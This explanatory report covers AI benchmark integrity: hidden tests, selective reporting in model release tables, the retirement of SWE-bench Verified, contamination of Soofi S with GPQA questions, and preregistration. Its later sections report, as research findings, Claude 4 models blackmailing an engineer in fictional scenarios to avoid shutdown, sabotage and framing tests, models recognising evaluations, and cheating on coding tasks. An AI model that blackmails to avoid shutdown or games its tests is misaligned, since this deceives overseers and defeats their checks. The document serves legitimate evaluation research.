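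Dave and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for others to test and say the simulation does not predict any real market. They assigned the weights of the public and hidden tests by hand and did not check whether any real hidden test shifts credit this way. The list of affected benchmarks also depends on the set-up. When the market started with an extra test of expert knowledge, the gap on Clinical and Legal Reasoning no longer widened in the rule-based runs. When the researchers counted only the customers who care most about safety, the classification changed for four of the 13 benchmarks.

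The simulation also leaves out companies' internal evaluations, which are an obvious place for trials that no one monitors. A simulated company cannot try many versions of its model on a private copy of a test and submit the best one, so the simulation cannot show gaming moving to internal evaluations.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled the private trials on Chatbot Arena. Companies could pay to submit several versions each month, keep the best score and get early information about the weights of new tests. In two pairs of runs with language models making the decisions, the average gap grew, as expected, by 1.1 and 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. But two pairs are very few, and the experiment changed the number of submissions, the early information and the companies' budgets together, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from picking the best score. The market became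 slightly less concentrated in these runs and more concentrated in 30 rule-based runs, but neither change was statistically convincing.

The researchers also outline, but have not run, an experiment on a company that sponsors a test and learns the test's weights before its rivals do. Their real-world example is OpenAI's role in FrontierMath.

### Which part of a score secrecy removes

This evidence supports a narrower claim for restricted access than its defenders or critics usually make. Hiding the questions removes the advantage of having seen them, but not the advantage of having practised similar ones. For 2024 models, having seen the questions added as much as 8 points on arithmetic and 16 on common misconceptions, but almost nothing on arithmetic for the leading models. Practising similar questions gave newer base models a lead of 7 to 19 points.

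| Source of a higher score | Hidden test of the same type | Equal practice for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Removed, while the questions stay secret | Remains |
| Familiarity with the format | Remains | Largely removed |
| Skill learned from similar problems | Remains | Lead shrinks, because rivals learn it too |

The figures show that an organiser can keep every question secret and still publish a misleading ranking. The saturation study does not change this conclusion, because its four private benchmarks could neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from secrecy. The figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show that practice always matters more than memorisation.

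The simulation adds a reason to check what a hidden test measures. An organiser could publish the share of questions devoted to each skill while keeping the questions secret. Readers could then see whether a medical test had drifted towards testing general reasoning. But developers would also learn which skills to practise, so the test would lose some protection against training on similar questions.

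To test whether secrecy leads developers to give their models more practice, researchers would need a benchmark that changed from public to hidden. They could give equal practice to models released before and after the change, and compare them with models tested on a similar benchmark that stayed public. If developers had switched from memorised questions to look-alike ones, the extra practice should improve the later models' scores on the hidden benchmark less, because those models would already have had such practice.

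## Company release reports: choosing which results to publish

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a report with a table of test scores, and it chooses which scores to include. A benchmark's operator can log attempts, limit them or hide the questions, but can't control whether a developer reports the result. A report could therefore mislead by leaving out scores, even if every test in it was well protected and honestly run.

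*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can publish results only from benchmarks on which their model did well, or build their own benchmarks, as Anthropic did with BioMysteryBench, a biology test it used to present Claude Fable 5.

### The choices behind a table of scores

A developer can make its model appear to lead just by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but the difference between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer publishes only the five benchmarks that most favour its model, that model will lead by about 3.6 points on average across the five, and typically by about 2 points on the least favourable of them.

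On Chatbot Arena, new votes removed the luck from a score chosen out of many private trials. Repeating the five published tests wouldn't help here if the differences between benchmarks are real, because the scores would be the same. Only publishing the other 15 results would correct the impression the five give.

Readers can't assume that a missing score was a bad one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. The most likely reason is that leading models had come close to the maximum on both. But a developer may also omit a test because it costs too much to run or because the result wouldn't suit its marketing, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

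A developer also chooses how to score repeated attempts, and different choices can produce very different but accurate success rates for the same agent. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's success rate was 60 percent on a single run but 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If one success in eight were enough, the rate would be above 60 percent.

The harness and its settings can affect a score more than the model does. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 percent on one set of software-repair tasks, depending on the harness. A July 2026 release shows how a setting can change a comparison between two models. Soofi S is an open German-English language model built by a consortium of German companies and research institutes. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste,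 Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compare it with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on Minerva-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

The team's first set-up stopped each response at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off many solutions before the model had given its answer. The team then removed the blank-line rule, raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and retested every model.

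| Set-up | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Soofi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a blank line, 1,024 tokens | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.2 points |
| No such stop, 4,096 tokens | 79.4% | 64.0% | 15.4 points |

The correction was clearly right, and Droste and colleagues disclosed it. It also nearly quadrupled their model's lead. If they had corrected the settings for their own model and kept the old scores for its rivals, the lead would have been 74 points.

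Developers sometimes mix results in this way, though with much smaller effects. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first week of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the scores in their tables and found that many of the competitors' scores came from public leaderboards or the competitors' own announcements. Quoting a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, but the new model may have been newly tested with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, while its competitors' scores are older or come from weaker settings.

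Two of the tests in those tables measure how well an agent operates a computer and automates office work. Anthropic and Meta reported very different scores for the same models on these tests.

| Test and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

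On AutomationBench, Meta gave Anthropic's Opus 5 almost twice the score that Anthropic did, so the gaps between companies' figures can't all come from companies understating their rivals. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in test version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring. A reader who has only the benchmark's name can't tell which of these is responsible, or whether a new model's lead would hold under a rival's settings.

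### How SWE-bench Verified rose and fell

In SWE-bench, a model must change code to fix a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check whether the change works without breaking anything else. OpenAI found that many of these tests rejected correct answers, so in 2024 it worked with SWE-bench's creators on a filtered version. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each. They rejected 68.3 percent, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score on this version was 33.2 percent, about twice its score on the original.

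OpenAI warned at the test's launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, because all of them came from public code. Developers adopted the test anyway. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how its scores became a regular part of launch posts and sales presentations, and companies used them to decide which coding tools to buy.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that others stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cited faulty tests and contamination. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that required details the task had not mentioned.

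That percentage applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had picked because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. If a model could solve none of the 82 by fair means, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so there was little room to measure further progress.

Some models had nevertheless solved tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 points on a test of this size. One task's hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This is good evidence that exposure to public code helped GPT-5.2 solve that task, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of the 31 successes came from memory.

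To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details they could know only from training. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact details from some tasks. Contamination therefore affected models from all three companies. But OpenAI published examples without rates, so readers can't tell which company gained most, which they would need to know to compare the models.

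An independent audit supports the complaint about faulty tests. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks, and it independently flagged both tasks that OpenAI had used as its main examples. Removing the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised average scores by 9.9 percent, and similar filtering across the study changed how some models ranked. The agent makes mistakes, though. On another coding test, 58 percent of its findings exactly matched faults that the test's maintainers had fixed, and some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had not addressed.

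Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better, so a score of 80 percent could be roughly right by accident. A one-point difference between two models would mean very little.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 80.9 percent. But OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too, and Wang and colleagues independently found the same kinds of fault, so the case for withdrawing the test doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

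### What developers reported next

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had checked the test for contamination and found fewer and milder cases. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also adopted it, announcing in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the test on its public dashboard and run every model with the same set-up. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8 percent on the test.

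The best score on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI audited this test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, while a separate review by software engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the test, five months after making it.

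These figures imply that the top model passed some tasks it should have failed. By the supervised agents' count, 4.1 percent of all tasks had tests lax enough to pass incomplete work. The other faulty tasks, about 23 percent of the total, had hidden or misleading requirements. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score 76.7 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least 3.6 percent of the tasks, about 26, despite their hidden or misleading requirements. By the engineers' count, that minimum is about 5 percent. The model may have guessed the requirements or remembered the original code, and the reviewers may have been too harsh on some tasks.

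Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about both tests without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. Other researchers therefore could not remove those tasks and recalculate everyone's scores.

Developers kept reporting scores on the public tests but added warnings. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its own checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

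The same announcements included results from tests that nobody else could run. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessor on an internal coding evaluation. In May, Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own test, CursorBench.

OpenAI's announcement gave readers too little information to judge its Expert-SWE result, a 4.6-point gap between the two OpenAI models. If the test had 100 tasks and the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 6.4 points, and the improvement could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the improvement would probably be real. The announcement did not describe the test's contents or how anyone had checked them, and it included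 no scores for other companies' models.

There is still a good case for internal tests. Their questions are not on the internet, so a web crawl can't add them to the training data by accident. A company that sells a coding tool can also base its tests on the work its customers do, and replace them when models get too good. OpenAI argues that privately written tests are increasingly necessary despite their cost, and cites its GDPval test, for which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the answers. A developer also needs accurate measurements to decide what to build, so it has little reason to deceive itself.

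That last argument applies to the tests a company uses for its own decisions, but not to its choice of which results to publish. A company can keep an internal test free of gaming and still report the results only when they are flattering. Ganhotra would hold internal tests to the same standard as public ones and have developers publish how they reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests impose, how they checked for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

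Since February 2026, companies seem to have shifted their attention to both newer public tests and private ones. The September launches relied heavily on newer public tests of agents, some with their own leaderboards, where outsiders can compare a company's figure with an independent one. But the companies also gave prominent places to tests that outsiders cannot check. A shift from public tests to private ones is plausible, but nobody has counted how much of a typical release table came from internal tests before and after OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified. Developers also had private tests long before then.

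### Reworded GPQA questions in public training data

Outsiders can learn of contamination in a closed model only if the model's outputs reveal it or its developer admits it. In July 2026, outsiders found contamination in an open model by reading its training data.

The makers of Soofi S had openly done look-alike training, using a dataset meant to teach the model the format of 25 standard benchmarks. The dataset contained reworded practice questions in English and German and made up about 0.05 percent of the material in the model's second training phase. Shortly after the release, people examining the published dataset noticed that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, including some from GPQA-Diamond, its most widely reported subset.

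Droste and colleagues confirmed the mistake. Most benchmarks have separate practice and test sections. GPQA has only test questions, but the site that hosts them labels the whole file "train" by default. The team's software chose sections by label, so it treated the test questions as practice material. The same thing had happened with three other benchmarks, which the report had not used.

During the second phase, the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, a gain of 11.1 points. Over the same period, it gained 9.0 points on science and technology questions from MMLU and 18.3 on a programming test. Droste and colleagues concluded that slow inflation of this kind looks the same as real improvement. A developer who watched only its own model's scores could therefore contaminate a test without knowing it.

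Nobody knows how much of the gain was false, because the consortium did not train a second copy without the GPQA questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally reported that Soofi S led Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. The two models share an architecture but differ in much of their training data, so that lead can't be used to estimate the false gain.

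The consortium removed GPQA from its report and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests that had included GPQA. The ranking stayed the same, but Soofi's published English average rose from 70.1 to 77.3, presumably because the removed tests were among the harder ones. Other corrections may also have contributed. Dropping a test can raise a model's average by several points even when the developer has good reasons for dropping it. In this case, readers could see the reason, and the change applied to every model.

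Project members told The Decoder that the episode proved the value of openness, since the error was visible only because the data was public. They are right that openness helps with detection. A company with private data could make the same mistake with the same labels, and the recall test that OpenAI used on SWE-bench might miss it, because a model trained on reworded questions may not reproduce the originals word for word. Ellamind, a consortium partner, also tested Soofi S on withheld questions and confirmed the general results, though this is weaker evidence than a test by an outsider would be.

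Droste and colleagues now check each benchmark's sections against its original publication, which addresses the cause. They also search their training data for word sequences that match the tests, though this search could still miss tests that were thoroughly reworded or translated.

### How much the published record leaves out

These cases involve a few prominent models. To study reporting more broadly, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database and checked whether each result came with the information needed to repeat it.

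At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the results. The limit on answer length, which changed the Soofi comparison so much, was missing for 95.6 percent. None of the results for agents included the required details of the evaluation's plan and limits.

Developers disclosed fewer basic settings than outsiders did. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had one result from the developer and another from someone else. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings, while the others had supplied 16.6 percent. The database relies largely on automatic conversion and copying from leaderboards, so it may count a setting that appears only in a long appendix as missing. That could exaggerate the problem, but probably not enough to overturn the main finding.

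Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Of 181 groups of results where several organisations had measured the same thing, 52 percent contained results that differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of that is chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the number of questions in a test. Reuel and colleagues don't report whether developers' figures tended to be higher, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give one example in which the developer's figure was. Google reported 71.8 percent on MMLU for an early Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.2 percent with the same number of worked examples in the prompt.

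Reports on dangerous capabilities are uneven too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in how they described their tests of chemical and biological knowledge. If developers have security reasons for withholding sample questions, the study suggests that they give the full details to an independent third party.

All of this measures incomplete reporting, which makes selective reporting easy to hide but does not prove that it happened. To measure selective reporting directly, someone would need the results that companies decided not to publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made an indirect comparison and found no significant sign of selective reporting, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

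### Registering tests in advance: the evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and weight. If a useless treatment has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one of 10 independent outcomes, it has a 40 percent chance of appearing to work on at least one. A well-known remedy is trial registration, which requires researchers to state in a public database, before they know the results, which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked.

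*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Around 2000, the institute's researchers began registering their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

| Trials published | Number | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

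The difference is 49 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 28 to 69, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also found evidence of how registration might have caused it. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Without registration, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main result, and about half of the later trials would have looked successful, a similar share to the earlier trials.

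The comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. All of the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so there were no unregistered trials from the later period to compare. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry sponsorship and the use of placebos, and neither accounted for the change. The result is consistent with a large effect of registration, but 55 trials from one funder are not enough to establish its size.

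Registration also works only if someone compares the published paper with the registered plan. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials and found that only 147 had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended. Of those, 46 reported a different main outcome in the paper. The researchers could judge the effect of the switch in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. A switch can have an innocent explanation, but innocent switches should not favour significant results so often.

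Ten years later, *COMPare* (2019), by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, still found the problem when it checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks. In 58 of 67 trials, the discrepancies were serious enough to justify a letter of correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The sample was narrow, and some editors and authors disputed the team's judgements. But these journals had publicly endorsed rules against switching outcomes, and although registration made the switches detectable, outsiders still had to look for them.

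### What carries over to AI

AI researchers have begun to register their own experiments. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, exact prompts, pass marks and scoring programs before collecting any data. The researchers stored these in a system that records every change, so any later edit would be visible. If they found a flaw after running the experiment, they left the original file in place. A developer could do the same for a release report by listing the benchmarks, harness, effort setting, number of attempts and rival models in advance. Readers could then see which promised results were missing and whether any settings had changed, as they did for Soofi S.

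Registration could also help with safety tests, where a company benefits from a low score rather than a high one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that developers publicly register examples of the evidence that would indicate a substantial increase in risk. This would make it harder to reinterpret a worrying result after seeing it.

The main difficulty with registration is that a developer can run the tests first and register them afterwards. A company can test a model overnight on its own computers. Researchers can hardly finish a large medical trial in secret before registering it, because it takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. In the earlier example, a developer who ran all 20 benchmarks and then registered the best five would keep the whole 3.6-point lead and appear more rigorous.

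*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that outside researchers write down their prompts, settings and analysis, along with a precise rule for choosing a model that has not yet been released, and run the deciding experiment once it is. Because they have no access to the model before then, they cannot try the experiment on it in advance. The method does not prevent the model's developer from testing unfinished versions for months before the release.

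A second difference is that drug researchers normally settle the treatment before a trial starts, while a developer who registers five benchmarks can keep training the model for those five. To prevent this, the developer would also have to register the finished model before running any of the listed tests, for instance by publishing a digital fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the model, but not earlier practice on similar questions.

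Registration would therefore be most credible for tests that a developer cannot run alone. If the questions stay on an organiser's server, the organiser can check its log to see whether the developer had already tried the test when it registered. ARC Prize's private puzzles meet that condition, and so would a FrontierMath-style test that no competitor could access. Internal tests do not, unless the company lets an outsider inspect its records. Registration has barely started in AI. Reuel and colleagues' database of 635 benchmarks has a field for a link to a registered plan, and the field is empty for all of them.

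## Alignment tests kept out of training

An alignment test measures whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives people or resists a shutdown. On Kaggle or Chatbot Arena, someone other than the developer runs the test and can refuse an extra attempt. With alignment tests, the developer often writes the test, trains the model and decides whether the result is good enough, so any limit on the test's use is self-imposed. The developer also has more to lose from a misleading pass, because it may then release a model that misbehaves.

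### Three uses of one test

A developer can reward a model during training for passing an alignment test, run the test on several models and keep one that passes, or leave the test unused until all other work is finished and then run it once. A calculation that alignment researchers debated in 2025 shows how much this choice can matter.

Suppose a company has many ideas for training a model, and 10 percent of them would produce an aligned one, which behaves as intended. The company also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass, along with 10 percent of misaligned ones. If it trained a model from each of 100 ideas, the expected results would be:

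| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so if the company tries one idea at a time and keeps the first model that passes, it has a 50 percent chance of ending up with an aligned model. Getting a model that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

Now suppose the company trains its models to pass the test. If a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, training will probably make that change and leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. Every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10 percent. Similarly, someone could look for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence, but if they advertised the sentence beforehand and offered a prize, people who speak no French would look up the translation.

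The 50 percent figure is more certain than the 10 percent, because it follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, while the 10 percent is a judgement about what training would do.

Keeping a test out of training does not help much if the test is weak. If only 1 percent of alignment ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. If the errors of several such tests were independent, passing seven of them would raise the chance from 1 percent to about 56 percent.

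### Testing until something passes

The 50 percent figure also depends on each attempt being a new idea with an independent chance of success. But one company's ideas share people, data and methods, so perhaps most of them work or none do. The extreme case is a company that keeps repairing one model: it tests a snapshot (a saved copy from partway through training), adjusts the model and tests again.

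If the adjustments never change whether the model is aligned, and chance affects each test independently, each extra attempt gives a misaligned model another 10 percent chance of passing.

| Attempts allowed | Misaligned models that eventually pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |

If developers use an alignment test to choose among enough versions of a model, the chosen version's score becomes almost as uninformative as if they had trained on the test. Real snapshots of a model share many of their errors, which would slow this loss of information, and some adjustments do improve the model. But when developers use earlier scores to guide later attempts, as competitors can on Kaggle's public leaderboard, they can also fit the test faster than they would by chance.

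The online writer nostalgebraist made a similar objection to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots and used the results to guide training. Whichever model it released was therefore bound to pass most of them, so passing was weak evidence of alignment.

Two co-authors of the report replied. One conceded that Anthropic had not kept any evaluation untouched until the end, but the team had considered which tests had already informed training and paid more attention to the others. The second said that the team had not worked very hard to make the model pass, and had varied its methods instead of repeating a fixed set of questions. The second also accepted that a developer who kept going until its best methods found nothing would eventually face the same problem.

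nostalgebraist suggested consulting some tests much less often, and ideally only once, but also saw the difficulty. If the model fails, the company will try to fix it, and the result has then guided training after all. To check the repair properly, the company needs another test that it has not yet used.

### When a test is better used in training

A published reply to the 2025 calculation argued that some tests do more good in training than in reserve. It starts from the same rule, written with odds, the ratio of aligned to misaligned models:

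odds after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1/9 before the test. An aligned model is 9 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass raises the odds to even. Training on the test pushes that ratio of 9 towards 1, but it may also make more models aligned. If training taught every model to pass and left 60 percent of them aligned, a pass would carry no information, but 60 percent of the passing models would be aligned, compared with 50 percent when the company keeps the test out of training.

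The benefit of training on an alignment test is most plausible early in training, before the model can fake the behaviour. It matters most to a company that can afford only one full training run, because a company with a larger budget could instead use a good test on throwaway runs to find out which ideas to drop. Training on a badly chosen test can also make things worse. For example, if a company penalises a model for admitting mistakes, the penalty falls more heavily on a mostly honest model than on one that never admits any.

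The argument therefore depends on whether learning to pass a test improves a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both published experiments on this in 2026.

### Anthropic's look-alike dilemmas

Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this. The test averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

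The researchers first generated scenarios with the same structure as the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts helped only a little. The results were much better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
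| Look-alike dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alike dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a user faces the ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice, so the training differs much more from the test. This dataset matched the best look-alike result with 1/28 as much data.

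The best look-alike data and the advice data appear equally good on the test alone, but their results differed on separate automated audits that Anthropic had kept out of this training. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on those audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of them. They call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. This is over-optimisation as defined earlier, and Anthropic could see it only because it had the audits as a second measure.

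Other broad training also carried over to behavior it did not target. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

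Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways.

Both models trained on look-alikes also tended to recognise the test. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios because the model, like Sonnet 4.5, often wrote that it was in an evaluation. The look-alike training may have contributed, but Anthropic reports no experiment showing this.

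The test also had some influence on these experiments. The advice data contained nothing like it, but the researchers used test scores to choose among many datasets. Luck could decide between two datasets whose scores differed by one percentage point, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 22 to 1 percent.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model for good behaviour in general, then measured that behaviour on tests they had not used in training. They built realistic conversations around 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering, and replaced 5 percent of the model's reinforcement-learning data with them. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with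 the same amount of computing.

The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Two further experiments make it less likely that the training overlapped with the tests. In one, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the model only on health conversations and tested it on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent. In the other, they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded rather than the topics it covered.

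Part of the trained model's improvement may come from being more cautious. On the alignment evaluations, it refused 23.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. In everyday conversations, its refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when the researchers looked only at questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. To check this, the researchers looked at the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The smaller gain on real traffic could mean that artificial tests exaggerate the benefit, or that ordinary requests leave less room for improvement.

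The 53 evaluations are not 53 independent confirmations. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of deception and a test of cheating in code may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty, which their training rewarded directly. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since a shared tendency would explain why the training carries over. But it also means that a test can differ from the training data in every visible way and still not be an independent check, because it measures much the same thing.

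The two studies support the reply's claim that some training improves behaviour well beyond the cases it covers. Only Anthropic's study compared such training with practice on look-alikes, so the evidence that look-alike practice doesn't carry over comes from one company and a few related models. Other experiments in 2026 found that a held-out measure can become less reliable during training even when developers train only on other measures, so developers need to recheck held-out measures.

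### What laboratories say they hold out

In advice to other developers, Google distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations. A team runs development evaluations throughout training to see how a model compares with its launch criteria, while a group outside the team usually runs assurance evaluations at the end of important stages. An early Google report, *Gemini*, describes development evaluations as a tool for "hill-climbing", which means adjusting a model repeatedly to raise its score. It describes the assurance datasets as "strictly held-out".

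Google's later practice is harder to judge from what it publishes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes specialists outside the model team who try to provoke bad behaviour and share only high-level findings with the team. But the card's safety scores come from automated tests that Google ran during development, which are the tests most exposed to tuning. The card gives only a short summary of the specialists' more independent work.

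Anthropic has been more specific about its blackmail test and related tests. Kutasov and colleagues state that these are held out from the rest of Anthropic's training, and they name the two released models for which this was not true, so readers can discount those models' scores. Anthropic also writes many test scenarios anew for each run so that a model can't memorise them. These measures did not satisfy the independent evaluator METR, whose main disagreement in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was over whether Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect enough of a model's misbehaviour.

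### What an internal log could record

Anthropic's co-author described taking into account which tests had already influenced training. A log would keep a record of this, so the company wouldn't have to rely on memory. It could include the basic details of each run, which version of the test the company used, who saw the result and what the company changed afterwards.

The failures are the most valuable entries. In the example of a company that keeps repairing one model, the model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned if it passes on the first attempt. If it passes after one failure, the chance is 10 percent, and after two failures it is about 1 percent. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report mentions only the final pass.

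A log could also include transcripts of what the model did. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that evaluators share transcripts so that others can look for cheating, and notes that evaluators can keep a test held out by sharing only a representative subset. It gives the example of SWE-bench, whose public records let people measure the effect of a loophole after someone discovered it. An internal log could let a company's own staff make the same checks.

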